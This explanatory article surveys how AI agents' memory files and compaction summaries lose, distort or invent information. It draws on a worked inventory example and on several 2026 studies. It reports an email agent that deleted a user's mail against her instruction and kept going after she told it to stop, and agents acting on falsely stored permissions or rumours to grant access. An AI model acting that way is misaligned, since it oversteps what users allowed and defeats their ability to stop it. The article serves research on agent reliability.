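# How AI Agents' Own Notes and Summaries Carry Errors Forward

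## How agents keep and reread records of their own work

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a purchase order. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses what to do next. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

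The model does not normally learn from a job while doing it. At each step, it has only its training and the text the software gives it. On a short job, that text is the conversation so far. On a job that lasts hours or weeks, the conversation is no longer enough, so the agent writes notes, summaries and lists of lessons, and later reads them back as information about what happened. These self-written records make long work possible, but they can also preserve mistakes. An agent that writes down a wrong number will read it again later, often with nothing beside it to show that it is wrong.

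### Why a long run needs written records

One reason agents keep records is limited space. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the reply it is writing. Its size is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the company's manual for its Claude models, gives a maximum of one million tokens. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts current frontier models at 100,000 to a million tokens, or very roughly 150 to 2,500 pages. Every message, reply and tool result takes up some of this space, and an agent that reads web pages or spreadsheets all day uses more of it at every step.

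The other reason is that accuracy tends to fall well before the window is full, a decline known as context rot. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave seven models fifteen office tasks, such as collecting every final exam from course pages and emails into one spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same while enlarging the surrounding data from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Google's Gemini-3-Flash, whose window holds about a million tokens, completed 64.0% of the tasks with the least data and 17.3% with the most. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a window of 400,000, fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. With more data, agents forgot earlier instructions, explored less and subtly altered facts when they wrote them out. These models date from late 2025, and the test does not quite isolate length. A bigger course catalogue also holds more exams to find, so some of the fall is probably due to the extra work.

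The four flagship models tested as search agents in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) often gave up or offered a hesitant wrong answer long before they ran out of context window, even on easy questions.

How much of this comes from length itself is disputed. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence giving "the secret code of the river" in a long text and asked small open models for the code. With neutral filler around the sentence, one model's accuracy stayed at 96% or better up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. A model divides a fixed amount of attention over the text before it, and rival sentences draw attention away from the right one. The share left on the right sentence explained 35% to 58%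 of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%. Liu tested only one artificial task on models of at most three billion parameters, and found that blank padding lowered performance on a test of general knowledge, so length can still matter. But the result is a concern for agents, because their histories can contain many rival answers to the same question. An agent that has checked the stock of one item every day for a month has thirty answers in its history to the question of how many there are now.

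### The kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The model, as it reasons | Before or between actions | The same model, within the same stretch of work |
| Memory file | The agent, through file commands | During the work and before a session ends | The agent in later sessions; often people too |
| Compaction summary | A model, when the software asks for one | When the history passes a set length, or on request | The agent, as it carries on with the job |
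| Searchable store of extracted facts | A model that picks facts out of conversations | During or after a conversation | Any later session whose search brings up the entry |
| Store of lessons | A model that reviews past runs | After a task or a batch of tasks | The agent on later, similar tasks |
| Shared document | Several agents, sometimes people | At any time | Every agent with access |

Scratchpads are usually the shortest-lived records. By default, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning a Claude model wrote in earlier turns, though some newer models can keep it. Once the reasoning is removed, a conclusion from it survives only if the model also wrote it in a reply or a file.

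Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a Claude model view, create, edit and delete files in a directory that persists after the session ends. When the tool is on, the model receives instructions to check that directory before doing anything else, and a warning that its context window "might be reset at any moment". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes in a file called MEMORY.md and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into its context. Entries beyond that limit are not loaded with the rest.

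Compaction replaces older interaction history with a model-written summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, the model writes a summary when the conversation passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), and the software drops every message before the summary. The operator can keep the latest turns word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, and a conversation that already opens with a summary can be compacted again. Cim and colleagues found that summaries were about 48% of the original length for 2,000 tokens of history and about 3% for 98,000. People can read Anthropic's summaries, but OpenAI encrypts its equivalent and does not intend it for human readers, so people can't find errors by reading it.

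When an agent keeps a store of extracted facts, a model has to judge which facts are worth keeping. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the example of a user who picks Python for one prototype. A poor extractor can store that as a lasting preference, which a single choice does not establish.

A lesson is more general than a fact: it is a rule or strategy that a model infers from past runs and stores for reuse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the model revises its stored lessons batch by batch. In the organisation-wide system of *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), what one agent learns on a task becomes available to every agent, so the store is also a shared document.

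An agent that starts a session by reading a progress log can pick up where the last session stopped, without exploring the same code or revisiting the same decisions. An agent that saves a customer's delivery address does not have to ask for it again. Zeng and colleagues found that managing the context raised success rates substantially. Their methods included compaction and memory files, but also simpler ones such as deleting old tool results, so the gain did not come from self-written records alone. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* attributes the gain from such methods to models continuing to search when they would otherwise have quit, because they had less text in their context.

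Liu's result suggests that summaries can also help by removing outdated figures. A summary that keeps only today's stock count leaves out twenty-nine old ones that the agent might mistake for it. But if the summary keeps the wrong count, it also leaves out the figures that might have exposed the error.

### The cycle, in symbols

Whatever the kind of record, the agent uses it in a cycle. It writes something down, the software stores the text, and later the agent rereads it, acts on it and writes again. In symbols:

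M(t) = W(M(t−1), B(t))

M(t) is the memory after update t, and B(t) is the batch of events since the previous update. W is the writer, usually the agent's own model instructed to take notes.

Other formulations are close to this one. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, compute the new memory from the old memory, the latest action and the observation that followed it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split the writer into two parts, one that forms candidate entries and one that merges them into the store. They also add a retrieval step, which matters for large stores because the agent then acts only on the entries its search returns, and a correct entry that the search misses has no effect on that action. In *LLM-as-RNN* (2026), the writer receives a critique along with the new events and is instructed to rewrite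 any belief that the critique shows to be wrong. This can repair a memory, provided the critique covers that belief.

Two updates in a row give:

M(2) = W(W(M(0), B(1)), B(2))

The first batch of events, B(1), appears only inside the inner W. If the first write dropped something or got it wrong, the second write has no way to put it right unless B(2) happens to bring the same information again. (A capable writer might notice that an entry looks odd, but it could only guess at the correct version.)

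Anthropic's default prompt for the compaction summary states that the raw history "may not be accessible" later and that the summary will replace it. After compaction, the summary is the agent's only view of the old events. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as working from the summary "as if it were the trajectory itself", meaning the full sequence of steps. A raw log, the unedited record of actions and of what the environment returned, changes this only if the agent can reopen it and has some reason to. With the log available, the writer could also discard M(1) and rebuild the summary from B(1) and B(2) together, instead of updating it incrementally as in the formula.

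Old memory also affects new memory indirectly, through the agent's actions. The agent reads M(t−1) before choosing its actions, and B(t) consists largely of their results. So a wrong entry can get into M(t) because the writer carried it over, which *KEEPER* (2026) examines, or because it shaped the events the writer is now recording, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) addresses.

### A wrong stock count, twice round the cycle

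Suppose an agent manages a bicycle shop's spare parts. Its standing instruction is to order enough inner tubes every morning to bring the stock up to 100.

On Monday the stock tool returns a count of 18 tubes. A cycling club emails to say that it will collect 15 of them on Friday, and the supplier's price list has tubes at €4.00. These events are B(1). In the evening the agent writes its memory, M(1):

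> 81 inner tubes on the shelf. Tubes cost €4.00 each. Supplier delivers next day.

The 81 is a copying error, like the altered details that Zeng and colleagues saw. The tool output is lost when the session ends.

On Tuesday a new session starts and the agent reads M(1). It subtracts 81 from 100 and orders 19 tubes, where the shop needed 82. The supplier confirms an order for 19. That confirmation is the whole of B(2), and the agent now writes M(2):

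> 81 inner tubes on the shelf, 19 on the way. Stock will be 100, target met.

On Wednesday the delivery arrives. The agent rereads M(2), sees that it has met the target, and orders nothing. If nobody has bought a tube in the meantime, the shelf holds 37.

M(2) is in a way worse than M(1) because it looks better supported. The confirmation is a genuine outside document, and its 19 fits the 81 exactly because the agent calculated the 19 from the 81. Someone who checked M(2) against M(1) and B(2) would find that the arithmetic is correct. They would need Monday's log or a fresh count to find the error.

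A more careful agent would have called the stock tool on Tuesday. But the note is partly meant to save that call, and an agent that counted the stock again every morning would have little use for notes about it. Lin and colleagues treat the missing check as the defining feature of what they call memorization hallucinations, in which an agent implicitly assumes that its memory is accurate and does not validate it.

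### Four kinds of fault

The shop's memory contains one specimen of each fault that matters in the study of these records.

- An omission is something true and needed that the record no longer contains. The club's 15 tubes appear nowhere in M(1).
- A distortion is an entry that misstates what happened or what was said: "81 inner tubes on the shelf", when the tool returned 18.
- An unsupported entry is one that no environment output or earlier record establishes: "Supplier delivers next day". Nothing on Monday bore on delivery times. The entry may still be true, and in the story it was.
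- A stale entry was true when the agent wrote it and no longer is. "Tubes cost €4.00 each" was right on Monday and becomes stale if the supplier raises the price on Wednesday.

Catching each of them takes different evidence. A reader can catch the 81 by checking Monday's raw log. The log also contains the club's email, but a reader has to realise that it will matter on Friday, and whoever writes a summary has to judge that in advance. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe compaction as a prediction about what the agent will need.

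Checking an unsupported entry against the log can show only that the claim has no source, not whether it is false. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives a natural example, in which a woman's plan to found an academy was recorded in a memory as the statement that she "is actively building" it. She might have been, but the conversation did not establish it.

The log doesn't help the agent catch the stale price, because the entry matches Monday's price list. The agent will learn of the increase only from the supplier's current list or the next invoice.

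## What a compaction summary leaves out and what it adds

The bicycle shop's agent wrote its notes in the evening, after the day's work, whereas compaction usually happens in the middle of a job, when the conversation grows too long.

### One compaction, step by step

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied compaction in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running an agent on one's own computer. It works like this:

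1. The software counts the tokens in the conversation and starts a compaction once they pass a set limit.
2. It sends the older part of the conversation to a model, together with any earlier summary and an instruction to condense both under five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user asks, and exact identifiers (file paths, dates, ID numbers and so on).
3. The model writes the summary. The software checks that all five headings are there, that recent identifiers survived and that the user's task comes first among the pending asks. If the check fails, the model gets one more try. If that fails too, the software cancels the compaction.
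4. The software rebuilds the context from the opening messages, the new summary and the latest messages.
5. The agent reads this and chooses its next action.

How many messages to keep word for word at each end is a setting, and Min and Chen kept the minimum. In the notation of the previous section, their agent continued from

P + M(t) + R(t)

where P is the opening prompt with the task in it, M(t) is the new summary, and R(t) is the latest action and its result. The check in step 3 covers headings and copied strings. It does not compare the other entries with the history, so an invented to-do passes as easily as a real one.

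Some systems keep less than this. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train models to write better summaries, and their rebuilt context consists of the operator's standing instructions, the summary and the last two turns. The user's original request survives only as the summary restates it. When they kept one coding agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, the share of real software bugs the agent fixed ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

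Timing also matters, because a token limit triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that had to establish four facts before it could name a mushroom. A scheduled compaction erased facts it had already verified, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom" when the answer was "Medusa mushroom". In the paper's tests of a small model on competition maths problems, answers changed between right and wrong 2,495 times after a summary, and 1,009 of those changes (40.4%) were from right to wrong. Lost information may not explain all of these, because a model that keeps working can change its answer for other reasons. Overall, the summaries raised accuracy from 38.9% to 41.4%, though the model also used nearly three times as many tokens.

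### An agent that did not know

The software compacts the context between two of the agent's turns. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) built a system in which a second program pauses the agent, has a model summarise the agent's context, replaces the context with the summary and lets the agent resume. To test it, Waites set the limit that triggers compaction to zero, so that a single message would set it off. According to the log, the summariser received 3,404 tokens and produced 541.

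Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. It said it had not, and correctly explained what compaction is. It agreed that its context contained a summary and accurately described the contents. When Waites asked how the summary got there, the agent said the system had supplied it at the start of the conversation as a "briefing or recap".

The answer was wrong but understandable, since the agent's context began with the summary. When Waites added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This was one informal conversation, so it can't show how often agents make this mistake.

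Some software does notify the agent of a compaction. Hermes, another open-source agent, puts a line above every summary telling the agent to treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026), a user's account of playing out a thriller with Claude over more than six thousand messages, reports that the Claude app went further. After each of four compactions, the app gave the model a note that the full transcript was in a file it could read. After a later compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed at a missing part of the story and got it wrong. When the user asked what it could still see, it answered that it had only a summary and its own notes. It then tried two ways of looking up the old text, and both failed. Knowing about a compaction is of limited use if the agent can't reach the original or guesses before it looks.

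### The email agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost a large number of emails to an OpenClaw agent. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had been sorting a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue then pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

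The agent began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". From her phone she wrote "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything", but the agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Accounts differ on how much it deleted. Goldman describes the agent deleting the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) give a figure of over two hundred messages, citing *The San Francisco Standard*.

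One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list", so the agent was still sorting mail into things to keep and things to delete. But it had lost the condition on acting. Such a condition is easy to lose. Yue stated it once, nothing in the inbox repeated it, and it did not affect the work until the first deletion. Meanwhile, every email the agent read added more text about sorting. The weeks of testing could not have exposed the problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger a compaction.

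Yue's own diagnosis, a lost instruction, can explain why the deletions started but not why the agent continued after it was told to stop. Yue had also removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, and wrote that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet".

The agent later reported that it had stored the approval rule in its memory as a hard rule. If the software reloads that memory in full, the agent will still have the rule even if a summary omits it. Waites's system has a similar feature called pinning, which lets the user or the agent mark text for the software to restore word for word after every compaction. Waites suspects that missing pins are behind news stories of chatbots sending problem gamblers to online casinos. In the scenario Waites imagines, a user mentions the addiction once and then talks about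 sport for four hours, and the summary keeps the sport but omits the addiction. Waites had not seen the conversations, so this is a guess, but it follows the same pattern as the email case.

A memory can also gain a permission that nobody gave. In one of Cerruti and colleagues' test cases, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later narrows this to lunches only. Then a routine entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model that kept the memory copied this category into the permission, so a $6,000 order for refreshments looked authorised. Across their tests, when a memory contained a false permission like this, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

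### Plans that nobody supplied

Unlike the purchasing record, some material in compaction summaries has no outside origin, partly because developers request it. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems, leaving out systems, like Claude Code, for which they found no official published prompt. Of the 29, 21 instruct the model to record decisions or next steps. Google, for example, has Gemini CLI record "The current plan and the IMMEDIATE next step". To do this, the model has to work out what should happen next, which the environment has never reported.

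To see how much of this ends up in summaries, Min and Chen ran 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for messages, payments, notes and so on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and also wrote the summaries. They set the limit at 4,096 tokens, far below what the model can handle, so that even short tasks would trigger compaction. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. They counted an entry as supported if an environment output or the previous summary established it. A separate model, Jev, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text, labelled the entries.

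| Heading in the summary | Share unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| All headings together | 17.9% | 26,881 |

The model rarely invented a file path or an ID number. It mostly added material under the headings that look ahead.

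The two highest figures should be discounted somewhat. Min and Chen did not count the user's task as a source, because it stays in the context anyway, but OpenClaw's software copies that task into every summary as the first pending ask. With 667 summaries, these copies could make up about half of the 1,384 pending asks. They count as unsupported under the study's definition but do no obvious harm.

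Jev also withholds the label "supported" from many entries that deserve it, so all the shares in the table are upper bounds, and possibly loose ones. Min and Chen had other language models label 300 decisions and to-dos under a written protocol, and Jev recognised only 64.2% of the entries that these annotators considered supported. The published percentages imply that the annotators found about 18% of the sample unsupported, while Jev would have flagged about 45%. The true figure for to-dos could therefore be well below 67.7%.

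Nor does unsupported mean wrong. In the same sample, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, against 92.2% of the supported ones. A model that knows the task can usually work out a sensible next step. The trouble comes from the remainder, because the agent has no way to tell a deduced entry from an observed one. (Rewording can hide the difference further, by dropping a "probably" on the way into the summary.)

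### Sending Leslie the movie list

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Nine of these came from a scenario with a faulty reference answer, which compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. For the other 35, language-model annotators traced the failure back to the action that caused it. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the environment output, 3 contradicted it, and only 4 were supported by it.

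In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The agent had to find out which titles Leslie wanted and pick them out of a note. The summary recorded the task as the to-do item "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent then sent every title in the note, including those Leslie had not asked for.

Leslie, the list and the text message to send were all real. But the user had referred the agent to Leslie's request, and the to-do replaced that request with the list, so an agent following the to-do had nothing left to look up. The to-do therefore left out the reference to Leslie's request as well as adding the list. The user's original instruction was still in the context, word for word, when the agent sent the message, but the agent followed the more concrete, wrong instruction in the to-do.

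Min and Chen classified 15 of the failed runs as cases where the summary changed the task's meaning. In five others, the summary added something to deliver. One user wanted only a refund, but the summary included a to-do to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted the number 8217 as an answer to a task that expected none. In three, the summary contradicted the record, for instance by giving $531.00 for one roommate when the payments app had returned different transactions.

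The count of 29 out of 35 depends heavily on a few scenarios, one of which produced nine of the failures. Counting each failure pattern only once per scenario gives 15 out of 19. Agents presumably follow summary entries in successful runs too, so the count shows that mistakes pass through the summary, but they might still have happened without it.

Another case comes closer to a causal test. A user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation from yes to no. But the summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. The task failed in two of the three runs with this note in the summary. When Min and Chen had the note removed, the agent succeeded all three times.

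### New additions at every compaction

Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in a summary reappeared in the next one, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Yet the average number per summary hardly changed, from 4.3 in the first to 3.9 in the second and 3.8 after that.

The model therefore makes much of this error anew at each update. In the formula M(t) = W(M(t−1), B(t)), that error comes more from the writer W than from the old memory M(t−1). The model gets the same task and the same request for next steps every time, so it can misread the task in the same way again even after a summary has been corrected.

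The figures probably overstate the turnover somewhat, because Min and Chen counted two entries as the same only if their wording was at least 90% similar. Some of the entries counted as new may be earlier mistakes that the model reworded. Supported entries disappeared almost as fast as unsupported ones, with 22.6% reappearing in the next summary, which suggests that the model rewords or replaces most of its decisions and to-dos each time.

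Their definition also counts the previous summary as a source, so an unsupported decision or to-do in one summary counts as supported if the next summary repeats it. This partly explains why the unsupported share of decisions and to-dos fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 29.6% in third and later ones.

### Deleting entries without a source

As a remedy, Min and Chen propose Source-Judged Compaction, which filters the summary after the model writes it. The software splits the summary into entries and uses a keyword search to find passages in the environment outputs that bear on each one. Jev then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary, "rather than only plans, decisions, or readings of the task". The software keeps the entry unchanged if the probability is at least 0.5 and otherwise deletes the whole entry. The agent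 sees only the filtered summary, and the next compaction starts from that version. The filter runs at every compaction because the model writes new unsupported entries each time.

They tested it on 168 further AppWorld tasks, again with GPT-5.6 Luna and three runs per task:

| What the agent kept | Tasks solved | Solved in all three runs | Hard tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
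| The full history | 84.1% | 78.6% | 69.8% | 12.1 |
| Only the most recent history | 53.2% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 30.0 |
| A summary | 76.8% | 64.3% | 57.1% | 18.6 |
| A summary without unsupported entries | 82.1% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 17.9 |

Dropping the old history did far more damage than summarising it. Dropping it did almost no harm on easy tasks, but on hard ones the agent lost information it needed and took about three times as many steps as with the full history. An ordinary summary recovered most of the loss, and the filter recovered most of the rest.

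The full history did best here partly because the histories were short. The longest inputs averaged about 12,500 tokens, which modern models handle well, so the comparison doesn't test summaries against histories long enough to cause context rot.

The filter helped less in the other three combinations of model and benchmark. With MiniMax-M3, the share of AppWorld tasks solved rose from 74.8% to 78.0%. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email, GPT-5.6 Luna gained about one point and MiniMax-M3 lost one. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose in all four combinations, by 2.1 to 8.9 points. The filter removed between 13% and 21% of entries and cost less than a fifth of a cent per task.

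When the model that had written the summary also judged the entries, the results were better than Jev's in one of the four combinations and worse than having no filter in the other three. Given the same entries five times, it also changed its verdict more often than Jev did, on 8.6% of them compared with 2.1%.

The filter works even though most of what it deletes is true and supported entries are correct only about as often as unsupported ones. This is probably because losing a true entry that only restates the task does little harm, since the agent can reread the task, while a false entry can make the run fail. But the filter sometimes deletes something useful. In one task, it removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not, and failed in two of three runs. The filter also can't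 catch an entry that has a source but draws the wrong conclusion from it, as happened with four of the 29 entries that led to failures. Catching those would require checking the summary against the world or against what the agent does next.

All of these tests had a single instruction that stayed in view throughout. Someone like Yue gives instructions over the course of a conversation, and Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would then have to count as sources, which they have not tried. The filter currently counts only the environment and the previous summary as sources. If a model summarising Yue's conversation had written that the agent must ask before deleting anything, the filter would probably have removed that entry because nothing in the inbox supported it.

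## How a tentative remark becomes a stated fact

Suppose a user writes "someone mentioned Alice was promoted" and the agent's memory keeps only "Alice was promoted". The stored sentence keeps the claim about Alice but omits that it came from an unnamed third person. It also drops the uncertainty by stating as fact something the user was only passing on.

Here the words "someone mentioned" conveyed both the source and the doubt, so dropping them removed both. A remark can also express doubt without naming a source, as in "Alice was probably promoted," or name a source without expressing doubt, as in "HR says Alice was promoted." Hedge loss occurs when a model drops words such as "probably" while rewriting a remark for storage. The stored entry is a distortion even if Alice was promoted, because it misstates what the user said.

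In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and its memory stores that Alice "was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". A later step reads this and gives Alice access she never had. The rewrite turned hearsay into fact and also changed the claim, since a promotion doesn't make a person an administrator, though Kwon presents the fact as intact and only its uncertainty as lost. Once the source is gone, a later reader can't check the claim. Kwon argues in a companion paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), that such a memory can be worse than an empty one.

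Models tend to drop hedges even when they are only asked to paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. One radiology report listed chronic lung disease as a possible cause of an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, each made from the one before. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so these percentages are approximate.

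### What the memory products stored

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) traced how remarks about a fictional person named Alice were stored and then acted on. It used three memory stores. In two of them, mem0 and LangMem, a model rewrites conversation into short standalone facts. The third, a control, kept each message word for word with the speaker's label in front. From a message that began with a broken coffee machine and later mentioned that Alice had "made admin last Friday", mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026".

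Both products turned the remark into a flat fact every time, and the control never did. But the control could only score zero, because Kwon counted a remark as rewritten if the stored version had no attribution, such as "said" or "user:", and the control puts "user:" in front of every message. Kwon also calls the remarks hedged, but the five wordings listed in the paper are just casual ("FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday"), and none contains a hedge such as "probably" or "rumor has it". The test therefore shows that the products consistently removed the source and the conversational context, but it can't show how often they remove a hedge.

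Results from tests with hedged remarks are more mixed. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon fed mem0 ten pieces of hedged hearsay. It stored something for eight of them, and a program that compares each entry with its source flagged five. The program also wrongly flagged one of five confident statements. mem0 recorded "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" as a promotion in late July or early August, dropping the rumour and adding a date that nobody had given. Zep, a memory service that reconciles new information with old, did not turn "probably an admin" into a stated fact for any of twelve people, but it did so with "rumor has it" for eleven of them.

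Models also leave out a lot of hearsay. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions. The histories contained claims that the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report about the user. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the model stored at least some of these claims as if they had more authority than their source gave them. Across all cases, models did this 17.8% of the time, stored the claim with its status intact 8.2% of the time, and did not store it 74.0% of the time. So models overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the claims they stored.

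Hedge loss also accounts for a larger share of errors in some kinds of text than in others. Kwon classified bad memory entries by cause. Of the 20 from conversations built around hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification, compared with only 2 of the 29 from business emails in the Enron archive. Most of the other Enron entries were wrong or invented. One recorded that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the sender had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report.

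### What the agent acted on

To find out which loss matters, Kwon skipped the memory products and put differently worded entries directly into an agent's prompt. The agent controlled access to files and could grant each request, deny it or escalate it to a person. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice was a viewer, but every entry wrongly described her as an admin. The table shows how often the agent granted access it should have refused, as a share of the 72 decisions in each cell. The "reportedly" row comes from a companion test of the same size.

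| Entry in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, as something "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
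| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin "but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that fully accepts the false entry reaches 81%, the maximum possible with this mix of requests, because it still refuses requests that only an owner could make.

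Naming a source made almost no difference. The supposed official record did no better than the bare assertion, and attributing the claim to a user reduced wrong grants only in Haiku. But most hedges reduced them sharply. A readiness to say yes does not fully explain the errors, because when Kwon reversed the setup, so that Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer, all three models tested wrongly denied her requests every time. Adding "probably" stopped the wrong denials in Sonnet and Llama but not in GPT-4o mini.

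Kwon repeated the comparison with an agent that approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. The bare, attributed and official versions again produced the same rate of wrong approvals, 38% on every model. Hedges helped less here. "Probably" left GPT-4o mini and Qwen at 38%, and only a note that nobody had reconciled the figure brought all five models to 5% or below.

"Reportedly" was an exception, as most models acted on it exactly as they did on a plain assertion. Other signs of hearsay also worked unevenly. In a smaller test, "someone said" led Sonnet and Llama to wrongly grant 35% of requests and GPT-4o mini 45%, compared with 85% for the bare claim. "I heard" stopped Sonnet from wrongly granting any requests but had no effect on Llama.

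Kwon read the reasons the models gave for granting access to Alice, who was "reportedly" an admin. GPT-4o mini and Llama never addressed the word and treated Alice as an admin. Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that it had no verified source, then granted access anyway. So a model can grant access either because it overlooks the doubt or because it accepts weak evidence. Kwon leaves open why "reportedly" has so little effect. One guess is that in news writing the word often introduces claims that turn out to be true.

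These percentages come from a few constructed scenarios that Kwon ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model picks its most likely output, so they don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in real use. The pattern held when three of the models ran at a higher temperature. Some of the models are also old. GPT-5.4, which Kwon added later, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay, including "reportedly", so newer models may handle hearsay better.

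### A role that Alice no longer had

A remark that was true at first can cause the same problem. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice was an admin, followed by unrelated talk. In the scenario, Alice later went back to being a viewer. If the conversation included that change, both mem0 and LangMem updated the entry and the agent made no wrong grants. If the change happened in a session they didn't process, both kept Alice's admin role as a current fact. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

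Kwon blames the rewriting and writes that the stored fact shows no trace of its age, which is only partly true because the mem0 example includes a date, around 19 June. The LangMem example has Alice promoted "last week", which is arguably worse than no date because the wording will be the same months later. Kwon also did not run the word-for-word store on these conversations, so we can't tell whether the original wording would have prevented any wrong grants. The agent could not have learned about a revocation that happened elsewhere from any wording of the stale entry, but a dated or tentative entry might have given it a reason to check.

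### Labels, warnings and a second source

An obvious remedy is to mark doubtful entries. Kwon separately tested a label saying that nobody had verified the entry, and an instruction not to trust the entry and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The middle columns below show wrong grants when the entry was false. The last two show how often the agent needlessly escalated when the entry was true.

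| Model | False entry, no label | False entry, "unverified" label | False entry, told to distrust it | True entry, "unverified" label | True entry, told to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |

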